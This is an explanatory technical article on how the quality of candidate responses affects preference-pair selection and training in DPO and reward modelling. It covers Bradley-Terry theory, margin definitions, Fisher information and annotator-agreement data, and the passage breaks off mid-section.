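# How candidate quality affects what preference comparisons teach a language model

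## Preference pairs, candidate pools and the three kinds of margin

Preference learning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons between responses. A person, or another language model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training on many thousands of these choices makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response that is preferred. Developers adopted the method largely because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

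What a comparison teaches depends on the responses it compares. A weak model, or a strong model facing a hard prompt, produces mostly poor responses, so most pairs drawn from its output contain at least one poor response and few contain two good ones. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes an open debate over whether hard pairs, in which the two responses are close, help or hinder training.

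### From samples to a trained model

Developers usually start with a model that has already learned to imitate written demonstrations, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. They sample several responses to one prompt from this model, and these form the candidate pool. An annotator then compares two of the responses and picks the better one, which produces a preference pair made up of a chosen response and a rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard recipe, in which the pool holds only two responses, so nobody has to choose a pair. A pool of $n$ responses contains $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, so ten responses give 45.

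To learn from verdicts, one needs an assumption about how they arise. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and sets the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. When two responses have equal rewards, the annotator is equally likely to choose either one. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being chosen, and a difference of 4 gives it a 98% chance. The formula uses only differences, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. Comparisons can therefore show how far apart two responses are, but not how good either is in absolute terms.

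A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a single response and returns a score $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Training picks the parameters that make the recorded verdicts most probable, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

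Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") response, $y_l$ is the rejected ("losing") one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The loss on a pair shrinks as the score difference grows but never reaches zero. If a model can rank every pair in its data correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its scores, which is why Deng and colleagues call regularisation or early stopping indispensable in that case.

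In the older two-stage method, reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the language model with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, training aims to maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

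DPO (direct preference optimization) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that penalised problem: the best model $\pi^*$ takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

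The constant $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels as soon as one reward is subtracted from another. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry formula yields a loss in terms of the language model alone. Let $\rho(y)$ be the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response, that is, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The loss compares this factor for the two responses in a pair and averages over the data:

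$$m = \beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big].$$

Each step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, by an amount scaled by the weight $\sigma(-m)$. At the first step the model being trained is identical to the starting model, so $m$ is 0 and every pair has a weight of one half, no matter how clear the preference is. By the time $m$ reaches 4, the weight has dropped to about 0.02 and the pair has little effect on the model.

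### Three quantities, one word

Researchers use "margin", or "reward margin", for at least three things. Separate names help.

The quality gap is the difference in actual quality between the two responses, as rated by people or by a judge (a language model or reward model whose ratings replace human labels). It does not change during training. The predicted margin is the difference between the scores that a reward model gives the two responses, $r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$. A poor reward model can get its size or sign wrong. The implicit margin is the quantity $m$ from the DPO loss, which measures how far training has moved the language model's relative probabilities for the two responses. It starts at zero and changes with every update. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Deng and colleagues use in most of their runs, an implicit margin of 1 means that training has multiplied the ratio of the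 two probabilities by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair from a widely used dataset for which the three margins differ. The response marked "chosen" was wrong and the rejected one was right, so the true quality gap ran against the label. The reward model that labelled the pair scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher. The language model's implicit margin was −5.5, which favoured the right answer.

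Some papers seem to disagree only because they use "margin" to mean different things. Huang and colleagues note that earlier groups had improved their models by selecting pairs with larger margins, while another had selected pairs with smaller ones. The first groups meant the predicted margin and the second meant the implicit margin. A single pair can satisfy both rules, because the reward model may score the two responses far apart before the language model has learned the difference.

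Whether keeping the pairs with the largest margin works better than random selection can also depend on the kind of margin and the dataset. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the predicted and implicit margins on the same pairs. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs selected in various ways, with GPT-4 judging the results. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, the pairs with the largest predicted margins gave a win rate of 66.25%, those with the largest implicit margins 30.75%, and a random selection 46.50%. On a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, the largest predicted margins gave 82.25%, the largest implicit margins 92.25%, and random selection 84.25%. The implicit margins here came from a separate small model trained briefly on a random sample, whereas Huang and colleagues define theirs by the current state of the model in training, so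 the two papers use the term differently.

Other papers use "margin" in further ways. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), a variant of DPO, adds a "target reward margin" to the loss, a constant by which the chosen response's reward has to exceed the rejected one's. In *MixDPO* (2026), the "preference margin" is the difference in log-probability between the two responses, without comparison to a starting model. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) uses the term for both the strength of preference in the labels and the reward model's predicted difference.

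When a reward model serves as the judge, as in many experiments, the quality gap and the predicted margin are the same number. These experiments have no independent measure of quality, so the reward model's errors are treated as facts about the responses.

### Ten responses to one prompt

Suppose a model produces ten responses to a prompt. Eight are bad, with true rewards of about 0, and two are good, with rewards of 4 and 5. The 45 possible pairs divide as follows.

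| Pair | Number | Share of all pairs | Quality gap | Chance that the better response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad against bad | 28 | 62% | about 0 | about 50% |
| Good against bad | 16 | 36% | 4 or 5 | 98% or 99% |
| Good against good | 1 | 2% | 1 | 73% |

If two of ten responses are good, a developer who labels random pairs will compare the two good ones about once in 45 tries, or 2% of the time. A larger pool with the same mix barely helps. With 100 responses, 20 of them good, about 4% of pairs contain two good responses.

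Only some of the comparisons in such a pool are easy. The 16 pairs in the middle row have obvious verdicts. In 28 of the 45 pairs, both responses are bad. An annotator can see that at a glance but has almost no basis for saying which is better, so those labels are mostly noise.

Real pools are less clearly divided into good and bad responses. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) plotted reward-model scores for 400 responses to each of two prompts and approximated them with bell curves, which have no gap between good and bad scores. The bad responses in a real pool also differ from one another, and some of those differences may be worth learning.

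### Choosing from the pool

Best-of-$n$ means sampling $n$ responses and keeping the one that scores highest. It can improve output substantially with no training. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used a reward model to choose among responses from a 13-billion-parameter model, which raised that model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 76.5% with one sample to 84.6% with the best of two and 91.5% with the best of sixteen.

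A best-versus-worst pair takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in the pool as chosen and rejected. Xiao and colleagues describe this as the conventional way to build DPO data without human annotators, usually with five samples per prompt. In the ten-response pool, an accurate judge would pair the response worth 5 with one worth about 0. If the developer saw only five of the ten, drawn at random, the rule would yield a good-against-bad pair 78% of the time and a bad-against-bad pair the other 22%. It would never yield the good-against-good pair, because any five responses include at least three bad ones. (Rejection sampling, which keeps only responses that pass a test, is another way to use a pool and has its own trade-offs.)

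Responses are on-policy when they come from the model in training. On-policy pairs compare responses that the model writes, while pairs from other models may compare responses it would hardly ever write. Many developers sample only once, from the starting model, so the data gradually become off-policy as training changes the model. Meng and colleagues therefore call their version "closer to" on-policy.

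Most of this work relies on model judges, since human labels cost too much at the necessary scale. Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4 with three students on 400 pairs, allowing ties, so random guessing would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average and with the majority verdict 68.6% of the time. The students agreed with one another on only 55% to 58% of pairs. By this measure GPT-4 does about as well as another human annotator, which is somewhat reassuring, but the students' disagreement gives some reason to doubt that each pair has a definite right answer.

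### UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval 2

Many experiments on pair selection take their prompts from UltraFeedback and share one test. Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback from 63,967 instructions. For each instruction, they drew four models at random from a set of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B, and collected one response from each. GPT-4 then scored the four responses side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

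The name "UltraFeedback" now covers preference pairs made in different ways. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, took the response with the highest mean score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. They picked at random, rather than always taking the lowest-scoring response, to keep the data diverse and make the training task harder. Their version has about 61,100 training pairs, by the count in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). Meng and colleagues, in part of their work, kept only the prompts. They sampled five new responses to each prompt from the model to be trained, scored them with a reward model, and kept the best and the worst. The two versions differ in who wrote the responses, who judged them and how wide the quality gaps are, so a finding on one may not carry over to the other. Regenerated pairs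 are still used, for instance in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026).

In AlpacaEval 2, the model under test answers 805 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The win rate is the average probability of a win. Judges of this kind favour long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts with three terms: which model answered, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the prompt. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how the model would have done with answers as long as the baseline's.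 With the same two instructions, the length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between anonymous models, was 0.98, compared with 0.94 without the correction.

Small differences on this test are unreliable. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports standard errors of up to 1.9 points for raw win rates, which implies a standard error of up to 2.7 points for the difference between two models if their evaluations are treated as independent. Comparisons across papers are even less reliable. *Olmo 3* (2025) replaced the judge with GPT-4.1, and *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) used versions of GPT-4o as both judge and baseline. Even for the same untuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meng and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 26.0%, while Deng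 and colleagues report 22.9%. The useful comparisons are between models that one team trained and tested in the same way.

### Two decisions about a pair

The question "Which pairs should we select?" covers two decisions. A developer with a fixed budget for annotators must choose which pairs to label before anyone knows the verdicts, and that choice depends on how much each verdict could add to what the developer already knows. When labels already exist, or a judge can supply them at almost no cost, the decision is which pairs to train on, and it depends on how training on each pair would change the model.

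The ten-response pool shows that the value of labelling a pair can differ from the value of training on it. Once a reward model is halfway competent, it can predict the verdict on a response worth 5 against one worth 0, so paying someone to label that pair adds very little information. Yet at the start of DPO that pair has the same weight as any other, and training on it pushes the model away from a response it should stop giving. The verdict on the two good responses, worth 5 and 4, is uncertain enough to justify paying for a label, but a single label will be wrong about 27% of the time, and training on a wrong label teaches the model to prefer the response worth 4.

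## What theory says one comparison can reveal

An annotator comparing two responses makes one binary choice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how much a developer can learn from that choice about the difference between the responses' rewards depends heavily on how large the difference is.

### Information in one verdict

Write $\Delta$ for the reward difference between two responses and $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ for the chance that the annotator prefers the first. Let $c$ be 1 if the annotator picks the first response and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the verdict, which is the log of the probability that the model gave to what happened, is

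$$\ell(\Delta) = c\log p + (1-c)\log(1-p).$$

The slope of the logistic function is $p(1-p)$, so the derivative of $\ell$ with respect to $\Delta$ simplifies to $c - p$. It averages zero at the true value of $\Delta$, and its variance is the Fisher information of the label:

$$I(\Delta) = \mathrm{Var}(c-p) = p(1-p).$$

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number. It adds up over independent labels, so if $n$ annotators independently judge the same pair, their labels estimate $\Delta$ with a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. The table applies this to the pool of ten responses, eight with rewards near 0 and two with rewards of 4 and 5.

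| Pair | Quality gap | Fisher information of one label | Entropy of one label (bits) | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad against bad | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 16 |
| 5 against 4 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.84 | about 20 |
| 4 against bad | 4 | 0.018 | 0.13 | about 230 |
| 5 against bad | 5 | 0.007 | 0.06 | about 600 |

Measuring a gap of 4 takes more than ten times as many labels as measuring a gap of 1. The only evidence about the size of a gap is how often annotators pick the worse response, and at a gap of 4 they do so less than once in fifty comparisons. Each further unit of gap cuts the information per label by a factor of about 2.7.

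The entropy column shows how unpredictable the verdict is to somebody who already knows $p$. It equals $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ and puts the pairs in the same order as Fisher information, but the two aren't interchangeable because entropy includes noise as well as information. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the extreme case of annotators who don't notice the difference between two responses. Their labels are fair coin flips, which have a full bit of entropy but carry no information about the reward.

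Both columns also concern the size of the gap, but often a developer only wants to know which response is better. Answering that question takes fewer labels when the pair is lopsided. Xing derives a lower bound on the number of labels needed to tell a gap of $+\delta$ from a gap of $-\delta$. For a 5% chance of error, the bound is 325 labels when $\delta$ is 0.1 and 4 when $\delta$ is 1. When $\delta$ is 4, one label is enough. So a first label on an easy pair is wasted only if the reward model could already have predicted it.

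A single preference label tells a developer very little about how much better one response is than the other. Xing reanalysed an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap was known on every trial. One choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Judging angles is simpler than judging essays, but the choices carried almost no information about the size of the gap because people were asked only which bar was closer, and people comparing essays are likewise asked only which is better.

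### Informative about which difference?

According to the table, the 28 pairs of bad responses are the most informative in the pool. A developer buying labels in order of Fisher information would label all 28 before the single pair of good responses. Fisher information depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so a tie between bad responses has the same value as a tie between good ones.

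Whether a pair is informative therefore depends on which difference the developer needs to know. Suppose the developer labels all 45 pairs once to find out whether the response worth 5 beats the response worth 4. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, treat comparisons as a network, with a link of strength $p(1-p)$ for each labelled pair. Information combines like electrical conductance, so the strengths of separate routes between two responses add up, and a route through a third response is weaker than its weakest link.

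The direct label on the two good responses contributes 0.197. Each indirect route, from one good response through a bad one to the other, contributes $0.0177 \times 0.0066 / (0.0177 + 0.0066)$, or about 0.005. There are eight such routes, so the 16 good-against-bad labels together contribute about 0.039. The 28 labels on bad pairs contribute exactly zero, because all eight bad responses stand in the same relation to the two good ones, and a detour from one bad response to another therefore adds nothing. The direct label supplies 84% of what all 45 labels reveal about how the two good responses compare.

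Two common selection rules, both described in *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), would miss that label if the reward model were accurate. Entropy sampling picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50-50, so it would choose two bad responses from this pool. The maximum-difference rule picks the pairs that the current reward model scores furthest apart, so it would choose the response worth 5 and a bad one. Trials are needed to show how such rules perform in practice, with real and inaccurate reward models.

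### What features change

So far every response has had its own separate reward, and labels on bad responses could teach nothing about good ones except through direct chains of comparison. Real reward models generalise. They turn each response into a list of numbers, called features, and compute the reward from those. In the simplest version the reward is a weighted sum $w^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the feature list and $w$ the weights. Learning the weights from comparisons is then, as Liu and colleagues put it, a logistic regression on feature differences. Let $d$ be the feature difference between the two responses. Shen and colleagues give the information that a set of labels carries about the weights as

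$$\mathcal{I}(w) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top.$$

The matrix $d_i d_i^\top$, the outer product of the difference with itself, grows with the square of the difference. If two responses are nearly identical, such as two copies of an answer with one comma moved, $d_i$ is close to zero and the label provides almost no information, even though each response is about equally likely to be preferred and $p_i(1-p_i)$ is near its maximum. Such a pair would rank near the top by $p_i(1-p_i)$ alone but near the bottom once $d_i d_i^\top$ is included.

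A case with one feature shows how far the ranking can shift. Suppose the feature is quality itself, with a true weight of 1, so the feature difference equals the quality gap. The information about the weight is then $p(1-p)$ times the gap squared. It is 0 for two bad responses, 0.20 for 5 against 4, 0.28 for 4 against a bad response and 0.17 for 5 against a bad response. It peaks at 0.44, when the gap is about 2.4 and the better response wins 92% of the time. In this case, a fairly easy pair gives more information than a close one. Shen and colleagues accordingly recommend moderate reward differences. They compare a pair with a very large difference to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

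With thousands of features, the direction of the difference between two responses matters as well as its length. The last layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 features, by Liu and colleagues' count, and each comparison gives information along only one direction among them. Comparisons between bad responses can therefore still teach the reward model something about good ones. Suppose one bad answer is rude and the other is off-topic. Judging which is better helps set the relative weights of politeness and relevance, and those weights apply to good answers too. But the comparison can't help with a feature on which the two bad answers agree. If two good responses differ only in whether the last step of a proof is valid, and none of the bad ones reaches a last step, labels on bad pairs won't teach the reward model to check that step, however many there are.

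Statisticians have several ways of summarising the information matrix as a single number. D-optimality maximises its determinant, which favours sets of comparisons that cover many directions. G-optimality minimises the uncertainty of predictions at chosen points, which the developer must specify. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimality partly because it avoids this requirement. This is a drawback when most of the pool is bad, because the determinant treats directions that distinguish between good responses the same as those that distinguish between bad ones.

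The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ depends on the reward difference, which is what the labels are meant to reveal. Shen and colleagues use the current reward model's estimate and update it as labels arrive. *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (Guo, Dy and colleagues, 2019) drops the factor, which amounts to replacing the logistic regression with a linear one, and chooses pairs from their feature differences alone. This needs no reward estimates, so a developer can do it before collecting any labels, but it no longer penalises pairs with obvious verdicts. In the one-feature case, it would always choose the pair with the widest gap.

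### Why margins keep growing

Easy pairs might harm training as well as waste labels, because they could inflate margins. Reward model training and DPO both minimise $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the reward model's predicted margin or DPO's implicit margin. The derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, so a training step pushes the margin up with weight $\sigma(-m)$, the same weight as in the DPO update. This weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

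Contradictory verdicts are what would stop the growth. Suppose many annotators judge the same pair and a share $q$ of them pick the better response. Their verdicts push the margin up with force $q\,\sigma(-m)$ and down with force $(1-q)\,\sigma(m)$, and the net push is

$$q\,\sigma(-m) - (1-q)\,\sigma(m) = q - \sigma(m).$$

The net push is zero when $\sigma(m) = q$. For the response worth 4 against a bad one, $q$ is about 98%, and the margin settles at 4, the correct value. The margin stays finite only because about 2% of annotators pick the worse response. If nobody picks it, $q$ is 1, the net push is positive at every margin, and the loss keeps falling as the margin rises.

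When each pair has just one verdict, $q$ is 1 for every pair, close or lopsided, so any contradicting verdict has to come from other pairs. Verdicts on similar close pairs often conflict, and a model that scores similar responses similarly can't satisfy them all. Verdicts on lopsided pairs nearly all favor the better response, so a dataset of obvious comparisons has little to keep margins from growing. Pairing the best and worst responses from a larger pool makes verdicts for the worse response even rarer.

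Statisticians have known a version of this since the 1950s. Bong and Rinaldo restate the condition for a finite maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the set of scores that makes the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. However the responses are split into two groups, at least one response in each group must have beaten a response in the other. If one group never loses to the other, the best-fitting scores put it infinitely far ahead. In the ten-response pool, with one label on each pair, there is about an 82% chance that no bad response beats a good one. The estimated gap between good and bad would then be infinite, although the true gaps are 4 and 5.

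*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) examines what an infinite margin does to a language model. If one response always beats another, the optimal model under DPO gives the loser a probability of zero, no matter how strong the penalty for moving away from the starting model is. The penalty is supposed to prevent such drift. The data can show a unanimous preference even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer a response, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time.

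Part of the trouble is that in the Bradley-Terry model, equal increases in the reward gap don't produce equal increases in the chance of winning. Going from a gap of 0 to 1 raises that chance by 23 percentage points, while going from 4 to 5 raises it by about one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a loss called IPO that uses the probabilities directly. It is a squared error with a finite target, so a margin above the target is penalized as much as one equally far below it.

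Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove a similar result about unbounded margins but treat it as an advantage. If a finite set of pairs contains no contradictions, a model that can scale up its outputs without limit can push every margin past any threshold, and a low DPO loss then guarantees the correct ranking. They prove that this guarantee fails for an ordinary network without enforced margins, because it can score two near-synonymous responses almost equally but in the wrong order, with almost no increase in loss. The two papers don't contradict each other. Large margins secure the ranking of the recorded pairs, but DPO increases them mainly by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero, and the same model must still generate new responses after training.

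In practice, several things limit how large margins become. Under plain gradient descent, a pair's weight shrinks as its margin grows, which slows further growth drastically. If the margin rises at a rate proportional to the weight, going from 4 to 8 takes about 50 times as long as going from 0 to 4, so stopping after one or two passes over the data prevents most of the inflation. Rafailov and colleagues found the shrinking weight important, since a version of DPO without it could make the model degenerate. Regularising the reward model also helps, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest this as a reason that the two-stage method may be more robust than DPO, which has no separate reward model to regularise. Finally, a network of limited capacity can't give two nearly identical texts very different scores, which limits the margins on the closest pairs.

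*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the ordinary DPO loss uses only the direction of a preference, not its strength. The size of the quality gap therefore has no direct effect on the loss. At the same implicit margin, a pair gets the same weight whether the preferred response is barely better or far better.

### Equal weights at the start, and judges without noise

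In DPO, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ on an easy pair becomes small only after the model has learned the pair, since every pair starts with a weight of one half. Pairs still differ in their effect at the start, because DPO multiplies the weight by the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. For two nearly identical responses this difference is close to zero, as is the feature difference in a reward model.

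Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pre-DPO* that giving every pair the same initial weight wastes data. They train the model once, replace the frozen reference model with the result, and train again from the original starting point. A pair with an implicit margin of 3 after the first round starts the second with a weight of 0.95, while a pair with a margin of −1 starts with 0.27. The method therefore favours pairs that the model learns easily, which is roughly the opposite of choosing pairs to label by Fisher information. It raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by an average of 2.5 points. That is about the size of the noise in a single comparison on this test, though an average over several models is somewhat more reliable.

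Fisher information also assumes noisy annotators, which many experiments don't have. A reward model used as the judge always picks the response it scores higher, whether the gap is 0.01 or 6. Then $p$ is always 0 or 1, so $p(1-p)$ is zero for every pair, even though the verdicts can still be informative. With such a judge, how informative a verdict is depends on how uncertain the learner was about it beforehand. Ten responses have about 3.6 million possible orders, so finding the judge's full ranking takes at least 22 verdicts, while finding its top-scored response takes 9. The judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, so the 27% error rate on the two good responses disappears as a source of noise, but any mistakes in the judge's scores remain, and repeating the comparison won't average them out.

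A judge of this kind also removes the contradictory labels that would have kept margins from growing. Huang and colleagues point out that DPO on such labels only ever increases the implicit margin, although in theory the margin should stop once it matches the reward difference. They propose ranking pairs by the shortfall, which is the size of the predicted margin minus the size of the implicit margin. At the start of DPO, this means taking the largest predicted margins first, which again puts easy pairs first, though only for training on labels that a developer already has.

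The other assumption is that the model is correct, meaning that each response has a single reward, verdicts follow the logistic curve, and the network can represent the true rewards. Xing tested whether a single score could account for 15,001 votes comparing language models in Chatbot Arena. The preferences formed cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) more than chance would explain, enough to reject any single score at the 1% level. The misfit was small, at about 0.003 bits per vote, and pooling different voters and prompts may have caused some of it.

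A network that can't represent the true rewards is probably a bigger problem for choosing pairs. The choice of pairs then changes the estimate itself, whereas with a correct model it affects only the estimate's precision. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that in this case DPO settles on the closest reward function it can represent, with each pair weighted by how often it was compared. For example, a reward model's only feature might be length, in a pool where the good responses are longer than the bad ones but the better of the two good responses is the shorter. The 16 good-against-bad pairs teach the model to favour length and the one good-against-good pair teaches it the opposite, so it ends up favouring length. Every further label on an obvious pair would increase the probability it assigns to the wrong order for the two best responses.

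## What annotation records show about close and lopsided comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model implies that preference judgments become more reliable as the quality gap between two responses widens. This is hard to check against real labels because nobody knows the true gap. Researchers instead ask annotators how strongly they prefer a response, or ask them again later, and see whether strong preferences are more reliable. They are, though there is less evidence than one might expect for such a common assumption.

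### Strength of preference in Llama 2

The largest record comes from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of chat models. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model and picked one. They then rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better or unsure". Meta collected over a million such comparisons and trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. On held-out pairs, the reward models gave the chosen response the higher score at the following rates.

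| Stated strength | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The figures mix annotators' errors with the reward models' errors. If the helpfulness model had ranked every pair correctly, its 80.7% agreement with the "significantly better" labels would be the share of those labels that were right, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of only 1.4. The model surely made mistakes, so the share was probably higher, unless annotators and model shared a bias, such as one toward long answers. *Llama 2* states that annotators agree more on distinct pairs but gives no figures.

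Meta also recorded whether each response in the safety data was safe. The safety model agreed with the annotators on 94.3% of pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, 56.9% of pairs with two safe responses and 59.9% of pairs with two unsafe ones. The first figure is inflated because Meta left out every pair in which the annotator had preferred the unsafe response to a safe one. The model predicted choices between two unsafe responses at least as well as choices between two safe ones. The choices between unsafe responses therefore weren't pure noise, as they would be if all unsafe responses were equally bad.

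As the models improved over the weekly batches, annotators increasingly had to choose between two good responses, so the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of strong preferences fell.

Meta used the strength ratings in training by subtracting a constant $k$ inside the reward model's loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)-k\big).$$

The loss depends on the stated strength of a preference through $k$. In the larger of two versions, $k$ was 3 for "significantly better" and 2, 1 and 0 for the progressively weaker ratings. When the predicted margin is zero, a pair with $k=3$ has a weight of 0.95, compared with one half for a pair with $k=0$. Its weight falls to one half only when the predicted margin reaches 3.

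Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 62.9%. Accuracy on "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on near-ties fell from 54.5% to 54.3%. The constant also pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts. Meta considered accuracy on distinct responses the most important for improving the chat model.

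### Newer agreement data

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal facts about them and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better. They could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change, so random answers would match less than half the time. The 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so on its own it could easily be due to chance. The researchers still dropped the slight preferences from their main analysis, which left 291 of 673 non-tied labels.

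*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that people judging pairs of arguments were more consistent when a model judge had given the two very different ratings. Their overall agreement was very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.118, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), the annotators were language models, and they agreed most on pairs from models of very different strength, such as Gemini-3-Pro and Gemma-3-4B. They agreed least on pairs from two sizes of the same model, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B.

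### Unstable ratings of clearly good and clearly bad responses

People contradict themselves even when quality is obvious. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched the PRISM dataset for cases where one person had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. An accurate explanation of geocaching rules got 89 and 15. Two responses repeated the user's message word for word, a plain failure, and one got 47 and 1 while the other got 91 and 50.

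In 25 of the 44 cases, Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the content gave no plausible basis for any preference. They selected cases for being inconsistent, so the 44 don't show how common such cases are. The annotators were also rating single responses rather than comparing pairs. A person whose use of the scale drifts from day to day will produce unstable ratings but may still compare two responses reliably. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when the quality difference is clear.

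The ratings of the repeated messages are harder to dismiss. An annotator who rates such a response 91 probably hasn't read it, and nothing obvious would make such lapses rarer as the quality gap widens. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't account for them, since its error rate falls towards zero as the gap grows. If annotators choose at random on one pair in ten, their accuracy at a gap of 4 drops from 98% to 93%, and a reward model trained on many such labels settles at a predicted margin of about 2.6. Careless labels keep margins from inflating, but they do so by making the reward model underestimate every gap.

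### Close, or merely unexamined

Inattention does more harm when it varies from pair to pair. Xing models this by changing the log-odds of a choice, which in the Bradley-Terry model equal the reward difference $\Delta$, to

$$\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_2)}{P(y_2\succ y_1)} = \eta + a\,\Delta.$$

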